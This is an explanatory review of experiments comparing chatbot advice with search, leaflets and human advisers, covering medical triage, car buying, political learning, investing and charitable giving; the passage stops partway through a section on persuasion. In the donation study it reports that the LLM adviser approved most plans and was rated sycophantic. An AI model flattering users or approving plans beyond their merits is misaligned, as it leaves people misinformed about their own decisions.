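# How AI chatbots affect personal decisions and advice-seeking: evidence from studies that compare chat with other guidance

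## What an advice experiment compares and measures

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can discuss almost any subject, and many users ask them about personal matters, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, where to put savings, whether to leave a job, or how to answer an angry sister. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science run experiments to find out whether people follow the advice they get and whether it leaves them better off.

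A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, fits it to the details the user has typed, and revises it when the user objects. Search results, by contrast, are written for a general reader, and a form asks everyone the same questions. The chatbot usually has only the user's account to work from, so the way the user describes a situation affects the reply. Someone who writes that a selfish brother forgot a birthday again has judged the brother as well as reported what he did. Chatbots also write fluently on any subject. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) links this fluency with greater credibility, and adds that users have little means of telling sound advice from unsound because the voice is the same across many fields.

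Testing a model by itself can mislead, because its advice takes shape in conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that an LLM asked directly how much of £97 to give to charity answered with the full sum in all 20 attempts. When the same model advised people in conversation, the figures it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

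### The judge-adviser design

Most laboratory studies of advice follow a design that goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, then gives a final answer. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (2023) and found laboratory experiments in about four-fifths of them. In the typical experiment, people estimate quantities, see an anonymous peer's opinion whether or not they want it, and finish within minutes. This only loosely resembles chatbot use, where people mostly seek out advice and can argue with it. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) still applied the design to GPT-3.5, and its authors knew of no earlier use with a GPT model.

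The first answer records the judge's initial leaning, meaning the option a person favours before receiving any advice. With numerical answers it also allows an exact measure of influence:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a new roof will cost 20,000 pounds, a chatbot estimates 30,000, and the homeowner settles on 26,000. The homeowner has moved 6,000 of the 10,000 pounds toward the chatbot's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the homeowner instead moved away from the advice, to 18,000, the weight would be −0.2. Researchers commonly reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

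Weight of advice measures how much advice influenced someone, but not whether it helped. The homeowner's weight is 0.6 whatever the roof really costs. If it costs 30,000 pounds, the advice cut the homeowner's error from 10,000 to 4,000 pounds. If it costs 22,000, the advice raised the error from 2,000 to 4,000.

A rough benchmark for the weight people should give advice is 0.5, because a judge who hears from one randomly chosen person does best, on average, by splitting the difference. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice, according to earlier work summarised by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in *Algorithm appreciation*. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this habit egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Kämmer and colleagues estimate that a single piece of advice still reduces estimation error by about 20%. The 0.5 benchmark assumes that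 the adviser is roughly as good as the judge. A more accurate adviser deserves a higher weight, so whether a weight of 0.6 is gullible or sensible depends on how good the chatbot's estimates are.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, the mechanical adviser in these experiments was usually a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in which simple formulas did better than human experts, and the experts he told about it were sceptical. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this resistance and attributed it to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, participants used business students' application files to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 such forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether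 the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The model outperformed people in all five of the paper's studies. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

Logg and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who read that the figure came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among people who read that it was the average guess of other participants. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 academics to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the academics on average expected aversion.

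The two results are compatible, because the experiments compared different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see a machine make mistakes. Logg and colleagues measured how people who had seen no mistakes responded to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people. Logg and colleagues also point out that later authors often cite the 2015 Dietvorst paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants in its control groups, who knew nothing about the model's record, chose the model more often than the human. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about evenly when choosing between a person and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that a good number moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

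### Comparison arms

A comparison arm is the group in an experiment that gets something other than the chatbot being tested. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that a difference in results can reasonably be attributed to what the groups received. The measured effect depends on what the comparison arm gets. Suppose 50 in 100 people choose the right level of medical care unaided, 60 with a chatbot, 60 with a leaflet and 70 with a search engine. The chatbot then improves choices compared with no help, makes no difference compared with the leaflet, and worsens choices compared with the search engine.

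| Comparison arm | Question |
|---|---|
| No advice | Does the chatbot change the decision at all? |
| Web search or the person's usual sources | Does it improve on what people would otherwise do? |
| Fixed text, such as a leaflet or a prewritten answer | Does conversation add anything to the information? |
| A human adviser | Could it stand in for a professional, a friend or a stranger? |
| A chatbot that behaves differently | Which part of its conduct, such as a readiness to agree, produces the effect? |
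| A differently designed interface | Would the same model help more in another form than plain chat? |

Plain chat, in the last row, is an ordinary text conversation with an LLM, with no added structure, warnings or decision steps.

None of these arms is exactly what its name suggests. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. A group that uses web search may therefore be reading an LLM's text too. In the donation experiment, everyone who talked to the LLM knew what it was, but only 64% of the people advised by a human believed that they had talked to one. The human arm therefore partly measured how people treat an adviser they suspect is a machine. The choice of human adviser also matters. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish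 Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT-4o with advice from UK lawyers. It told only some of its 100 participants who had written each piece of advice, which separates the appeal of the text from the appeal of its author.

Experiments that compare interfaces keep the model the same and change what it does for the user. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 21 people make investment decisions with two assistants. One recommended funds, while the other asked users to write out their own reasoning and then inserted comments into it. Such an experiment can show which design works better, but it needs a condition with no assistant to show whether either design is better than none.

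### Following right advice and wrong advice

Many personal decisions, such as whether to go to hospital or stay at home, can't be measured on a scale. The basic measure for these is advice-following, which means doing what the adviser recommended, as reported by the person or observed by the researchers. Following advice is weak evidence of influence when the person was going to do the same thing anyway. In a trial run with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed a two-option choice after advice that agreed with it. The researchers afterwards showed participants only advice that contradicted their first choice.

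Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Take 100 two-option choices in which the AI is right 80 times:

| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 (user right) | 4 (user wrong: under-reliance) | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 16 (user wrong: over-reliance) | 4 (user right) | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

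The user is right 80 times, 76 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. This matches the AI's own score, so the total alone doesn't reveal a problem. But the user followed 16 of the 20 wrong answers (80%) and rejected only 5% of the right ones.

Now imagine a more sceptical user who follows 64 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. This user is also right 80 times. If both users keep following right and wrong answers at the same rates with a worse chatbot, one that is right 60 times in 100, the sceptical user still scores 80 while the first user drops to 65.

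Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy is not enough to determine how people rely on AI advice, because the joint score of person and AI can rise either when people adopt more correct advice or when they get better at spotting errors. This distinction mattered in their preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses and analysis the researchers recorded before collecting data), in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Some of them could see that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications, and this made them follow its advice more, even though the AI was right 75% of the time with or without such agreement.

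*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises a similar distinction between how often a person follows the AI and how well the person can tell one case from another. The user in the table follows the AI 92 times in 100. Someone who followed it that often, but in randomly chosen cases, would be right about 75 times, so the user's ability to tell cases apart adds about five correct decisions.

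Definitions vary between studies, and a 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only limited work towards agreeing on measures. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses the broad definition above. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses a narrower one, which counts over-reliance only when a person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer. If the user in the table had already favoured the wrong option in 10 of the 16 bad cases, the broad count would be 16 and the narrow count 6. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that the AI misled question-answering teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Because this rate uses the narrow definition, it is not comparable with a broad rate from another experiment.

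### Outcomes that can come apart

Studies of advice report at least seven kinds of outcome. Trust is how willing people are to make themselves vulnerable to the adviser, and researchers usually ask people to rate it on a scale. Intention is what people say they would do. Choice is what they pick during the experiment, and an incentivised decision is a choice with real money at stake. Accuracy is how well people's answers match a known right answer, and confidence is how sure they feel of their own answers. Later action is what they do in the following days or weeks, and well-being includes outcomes such as mood or loneliness.

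People who trust advice may not follow it, and following it may not lead to better results. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates trust from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice, and cites evidence that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about. Participants in the donation experiment preferred the LLM's advice to a human's, but the sums they gave did not differ between the LLM group, the human group and the group with no adviser. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that features of a task can change how much people rely on an AI without changing the trust they report. The study of legal advice asked people how willing they would be to act on it, but people who say they would write to their landlord may not do so.

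Accuracy and confidence can move in opposite directions. Following good advice is usually rational, which makes excessive deference hard to detect. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, about small visual details in films such as the colour of a team's shirts. In one of their experiments, among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI's answers cut the share of correct responses from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale. Because the questions were chosen to make the model fail, the results are weak evidence of how often chatbots err in ordinary use. They do show that a user's sense of being helped is poor evidence of help. Good advisers can have a milder version of the same effect. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice merely agreeing with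 a first opinion can make an already overconfident person more so.

The last two outcomes depend on much besides the advice. A correct decision to see a doctor does not help a patient who cannot get an appointment, and a person who makes a sensible choice in a laboratory may abandon it within a week of returning to family life.

### Decisions with no right answer

Researchers have no answer key for a decision such as whether to move in with a partner. The simplest way to study such decisions is to measure only how much advice influences them. For example, there is no correct amount to give to charity, but researchers can compare what people give with an adviser to what a similar group gives without one.

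To judge the quality of a decision, researchers need a standard outside the decision itself. Reicherts and colleagues used an investment task with no objectively right portfolio, but they told participants to invest for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted diversified investments and would hold them for about ten years. A portfolio can be judged by how well it suits that person. When participants make their own decisions, the standard can be their own values. For example, researchers might ask people choosing between jobs to rank pay, security and time at home, and later check the choice against the ranking. They need to collect the ranking before the conversation starts, because the chatbot may change it.

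Some questions of taste can be checked later. A person can predict how much they will enjoy a film, then watch it and compare. Kämmer and colleagues found that advice tends to improve such predictions. For larger decisions, researchers can ask people weeks or months later whether they regret their choice. Regret is a noisy measure, because a good decision can turn out badly through luck and people grow attached to whatever they chose, so the comparison arm matters as much here as it does for other measures.

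An experiment on advice about a quarrel might measure whether the two people are speaking again, whether one apologised, or how each now rates the relationship. A report from the chatbot's user alone is weak evidence, because the user may feel vindicated and the other person may have a different account.

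## Experiments comparing chatbots with web search and usual sources

Someone with a bad headache who does not ask a chatbot will usually search the web, check a health service's website or rely on what they already know. Several trials therefore let the comparison group use ordinary sources. The most detailed of these trials concerns medicine, where many people now ask a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots advise patients on the urgency of their symptoms, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among people who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

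### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

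Participants imagined that they were the patient and completed up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models or to a control group. The researchers chose GPT-4o because the public was most likely to use it, Llama 3 because developers can build specialised medical tools on it, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each group gave 600 answers.

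The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models to see how they performed without a user.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than the people using models | no significant difference from them |

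People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail) of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If 33 in 100 chatbot users named one, about 46 in 100 people in the control group would. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with about 43% of choices right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

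The chatbots could have improved one outcome much more than the other. A person who always followed GPT-4o's choice of care would have been right about 65% of the time, well above 43%, but following Llama 3's would have added only about six points. Other research suggests that models of that period had a modest advantage over laypeople at this task. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that LLMs working alone chose the right level of care in 58 to 76% of cases, compared with 47 to 62% for laypeople.

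The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that listed more conditions had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. This rule can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because it applied to both.

### Where the information was lost

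A relevant condition could be lost at two points, in the chatbot's conversation with the participant and in the participant's final answer. GPT-4o named one in 94.7% of its direct answers but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. The figure fell from 99.2% to 67.0% for Llama 3 and from 90.8% to 73.2% for Command R+. About two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but barely a third of the participants' final answers did.

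Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

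The models caused some of the losses. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it wrote at length about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most worrying pair of transcripts, which concern the student at the cinema whose headache comes from bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, but the messages differed in that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic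 sign of this kind of bleed, and a layperson could easily leave it out. The first answer was still bad, because the three symptoms both participants reported can together point to meningitis.

Users also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seem to have treated the model as they would a person, and one of them mentioned how confident it had seemed.

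Two ways of testing a medical chatbot without human participants would have missed these problems. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while people using it for that scenario scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o instructed to play patients without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none.

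### Are people better off without the chatbot?

On their project page, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement. The trial supports part of this. People using their usual sources were clearly better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, but no better at choosing what to do, which determines whether a patient gets care in time. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) is closer to the evidence. It reports that chatbots did not help people make better decisions than other methods did.

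The study's design does not fully support the claim about people's own judgement. People in the control group chose whether to search or rely on what they knew, and those who didn't search may have known more about medicine to begin with. Testing unaided judgement would require randomly assigning a group to answer without help.

The trial found no significant difference in how often participants chose the right course of action, but it can't rule out a small benefit or harm from the chatbots. With 600 answers in each group and about 43% of them right, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points. The participants were also reading about symptoms they did not have. A real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover, but may also be frightened or in pain.

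Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on one outcome and worse on the other.

In an earlier trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared laypeople's decisions about what care to seek before and after they used a tool. Those who used an LLM were right about 55% of the time beforehand and also did not improve, although a good questionnaire-led symptom checker did help its users.

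### Later models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit.

Tests without human users give reasons for caution. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which the consumer product ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases manageable at home. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes an experiment with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. When the models had only sparse details, such as the age and sex of a patient with abdominal pain, they drew premature conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well with more complete information. If the public's opening messages still resemble those in the Oxford transcripts, many conversations start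 with the kind of sparse details that led to these errors.

A much larger trial with newer models ran in mainland China from April to July 2025. Its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, gives a target of 6,360 adults, randomly assigned to use DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible diagnoses and chose one of four levels of care, then used the assigned tool and answered again. Because participants first answered without help, this trial can show whether either tool is better than unaided judgement, which the Oxford trial could not.

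The entry gives no results. Under its exclusion rule, the researchers drop people in the search group who finish in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finish in under six. This could remove a hurried chatbot user while keeping an equally hurried searcher, which might make the chatbot look better than it is.

### Choosing a car

Shopping is a simpler test because the question can contain every fact the tool needs. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans in spring 2023 to imagine running an urban delivery service. Participants chose between two sport utility vehicles five times, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a traditional search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences but, unlike a typical chatbot,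 could not refer back to earlier questions.

People with the LLM averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine. They made fewer queries (1.9 rather than 2.5) but asked for more in each one. A searcher might look up one car's length and then its cargo space, while an LLM user might name both cars and ask which had the better ratio of cargo space to length. On the first four choices, which the researchers call easy, LLM users were faster and about as accurate. They were right 95.3% of the time and searchers 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

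For the fifth choice, the researchers deliberately included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because they knew from testing that GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down. This error made the cargo space look smaller than it was. Searchers were still right 93% of the time, but only 47% of LLM users were.

The query records show how this happened. Of the 51 people with the LLM, the 27 who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the 24 who received a right answer all chose the right one. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the false figure was abnormally small for a large vehicle, yet nobody who saw it asked again. Most people misled after a single query had pasted in the question from the instructions. Those who used their own words got a correct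 reply more often, and all 11 people who asked four or more questions got one.

LLM users and searchers rated their results equally reliable, but LLM users enjoyed the task far more, scoring it 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1. Current models may well give the 4Runner's dimensions correctly, so the 47% figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would mislead a car buyer today. The more lasting finding is that none of the users who received a wrong answer questioned it.

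### Political facts and debated topics

Some people consult a chatbot to understand an issue before deciding how to vote or what to think. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again.

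Of the trials' 2,858 participants, only 1,147 took part in the comparison with search, using either an internet search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Researching a topic made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, almost equally with either tool. In the researchers' statistical model, the benefit of researching a topic was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range includes every difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, but also larger ones, so the trial can't rule out a small advantage for either tool.

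Chatbot users finished both research tasks in 17.9 minutes on average, about two minutes faster than people who used web search. The other 1,711 participants all used GPT-4o. Instructing it to persuade them or to support their existing beliefs made no measurable difference to what they learned.

UK AISI's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, suggests that worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The trials support that view for people who deliberately look up a well-known issue in a short session. The researchers tested chatbots from 2024 and did not study newer ones that search the web for current information.

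American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google or neither. ChatGPT users learned more than people who used neither, and on most measures they did about as well as Google users. People who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material somewhat better.

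Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, used a more recent model, gpt-5-mini, and a harder measure of learning. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. Participants then researched the proposal with a chatbot or a search engine, listed arguments again and explained their own position. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and searchers added 2.58. On a 0-to-4 scale of critical reasoning, chatbot users' explanations averaged 2.82 and searchers' averaged 2.85. Neither difference was significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect less than a moderate effect.

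Here the chatbot users took longer, 8.0 minutes compared with 5.5. The researchers suggest that people may have found the chatbot more engaging or had more text to read. The extra time did not lead to more learning.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also discuss a larger set of experiments with results unfavorable to chatbots. Across 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from LLM summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. The advice they then wrote for others was also shallower, and others were less likely to adopt it. The two findings can both be true, because a count of arguments may not capture depth of knowledge. Someone can list five points against school uniforms without understanding any of them well enough to advise a friend.

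### Supplying facts and noticing errors

The table compares the results of chatbot users with those of people who used search or their usual sources. Times for the car choices are averages across all five choices.

| Experiment and task | Models | Result with chatbot | Time: chatbot and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues: name a condition | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Worse | – |
| Bean and colleagues: choose care | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | No clear difference | – |
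| Spatharioti and colleagues: easy car choices | GPT-3.5 | No clear difference | 1.6 and 3.4 minutes |
| Spatharioti and colleagues: car choice where the model erred | GPT-3.5 | Much worse | 1.6 and 3.4 minutes |
| Luettgau and colleagues: political facts | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | No clear difference | 17.9 and 19.8 minutes |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen: debated topics | gpt-5-mini | No clear difference | 8.0 and 5.5 minutes |

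The large time saving came in the car task, where a searcher had to collect four measurements and do some arithmetic, while an LLM user could get a finished answer from one question. Research on a debated topic has no clear end point, and a chatbot can always supply more to read.

Accuracy is harder to explain, but chatbots may fail people who don't know which facts to supply. The experiments partly fit this idea. A question about two named cars or about immigration policy needs no further facts, but only the patient knows the facts of an illness and has to choose which ones to mention. When given every fact, the models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition far more often than they did in conversation.

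Missing facts can't fully explain the errors, though. Most of the people whom GPT-3.5 misled about the 4Runner had given it the entire question word for word. In the Oxford trial, a relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations despite users' omissions, but about half of those users still left it out of their answers.

A second possibility is that users can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A simple formula shows where this matters:

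user's accuracy = (share of users given a right answer × share of them who adopt it) + (share given a wrong answer × share of them who get it right anyway)

For the 4Runner, 24 of 51 car buyers received a right answer and all adopted it. None of the other 27 answered correctly, so accuracy was 47% and every error came from over-reliance. With GPT-4o in the Oxford trial, 65.7% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers did. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the people who were shown a relevant condition used it. These users relied too little on good suggestions, which had reached them mixed in with bad ones. Both they and the car buyers had trouble judging the answers they were shown.

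Search results make this judgement easier because they show where a figure comes from and whether other pages agree with it. Changing the LLM tool can also help. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the figures that the model had generated with low confidence, and accuracy on a similar trap question roughly doubled. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because the colouring gave people a reason to doubt some figures but no new facts about the cars.

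The political trials provide little evidence about whether people notice errors, because the researchers did not pick statements the chatbots were known to get wrong. If the chatbots were mostly right, even a user who believed every answer would have learned as much as a careful searcher.

People with medical training should be better at supplying facts and noticing errors, but the evidence on whether LLMs help them is mixed. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. But Bean and colleagues cite another study in which doctors with an LLM did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the LLM alone. Doctors know which symptoms to report, so this finding suggests that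 people can also lose the benefit of a good answer by sticking with their own.

For someone who can't spot errors, the value of a chatbot depends on how often it makes them. Suppose that LLM users' small advantage on the easy car choices, 95.3% to 92.3%, was real, and that all the remaining questions were like the 4Runner one, where they trailed by 47% to 93%. Searchers would then do better overall if more than about 6% of the questions were like the 4Runner one. The buyers in that experiment had no way of knowing this percentage, and those who were misled did not notice.

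## Experiments comparing chatbots with human advisers and fixed text

Someone deciding where to put their savings can ask a friend, pay a professional or read a guide instead of asking a chatbot. Researchers have compared chatbots with several kinds of human adviser and with fixed text.

### Preferring a human adviser

*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian news site, describes three investment experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, with more than 1,250 participants in total. Most participants initially said they would rather get financial advice from a person than from an AI. In the investment task, which used the judge-adviser design, they gave a first answer, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and then gave a final answer. They could win or lose real money. The AI's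 advice influenced their answers about as much as the human advice did.

In one of the experiments, the less people trusted AI, the more they preferred a human adviser, but low trust did not make them less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice. If so, being sceptical of AI does little to protect people from its bad advice.

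In one of the first two experiments, Musso and Kappes (2023) had 138 people play 32 rounds of the investment game, and in the other they had 578 people play 26 rounds. Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports that people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. This exception to the general result doesn't show up in the average across all participants.

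Musso and Kappes did not test how accurate or profitable the AI's recommendations were, so their results do not show that people should follow the two sources equally. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the LLMs tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. This caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, though the professionals' fees would offset much of that difference.

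The preference for people also depends on the problem. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser, and would pay more for one, even when the researchers described both advisers as similarly competent. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. Without a chatbot, someone ashamed of a gambling debt may get no advice at all. Familiarity can matter too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people feel more positively about an AI's ethical advice once they see how good it can be.

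AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the investment experiments. The results may differ because the meta-analysis covers how people perceive advice, while Musso and Kappes measured how much advice changed people's investments.

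Another possible reason is that "human adviser" can mean anyone from a stranger to a romantic partner. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research in which people accepted investment advice more readily from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about their financial well-being. Giving the AI a name narrowed the gap. Experiments that use strangers as advisers leave out the influence of feeling cared for.

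### Better ratings, similar donations

The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* let people talk with their adviser instead of receiving a single recommendation. It had 572 participants, about 150 of whom acted as human advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the charity Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The researchers told ChatGPT what the decision was and asked it to stay on topic, but gave it no view to promote.

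| | LLM adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating: rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average rating: trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average rating: sycophantic | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 | – |
| Adviser approved of the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The rating for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or merits warrant) came from questions about whether the adviser had agreed with the person's first opinion and reassured them about it. The ratings differed widely, but the differences in donations are small enough to be due to chance. The LLM may still have affected donations. People it advised gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser, and the reported statistics are compatible with a true difference from about £10 less to £1 more.

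The conversations suggest that such a well-regarded adviser changed so little because it approved of people's plans, which gave them little reason to change them. The LLM never openly challenged what someone planned to do, and the human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. People stated a provisional amount before they talked to anyone, and this amount strongly predicted their final one.

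The human advisers were also a weak comparison group. They were anonymous strangers who wrote about 65 words each, and they shared facts about the charity or explained their recommendations much less often than the LLM did. The ratings show that people preferred the LLM to a stranger with little preparation, but a knowledgeable friend might have done much better.

### Arguing back

People may respond differently to an adviser who disagrees with them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises a series of experiments by Geoff Tomaino and a co-author, Jung, in which an AI tried to change participants' minds. The researchers presented it to some participants as an AI and to others as a person. An AI did the persuading in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of believing the persuader was an AI rather than a person.

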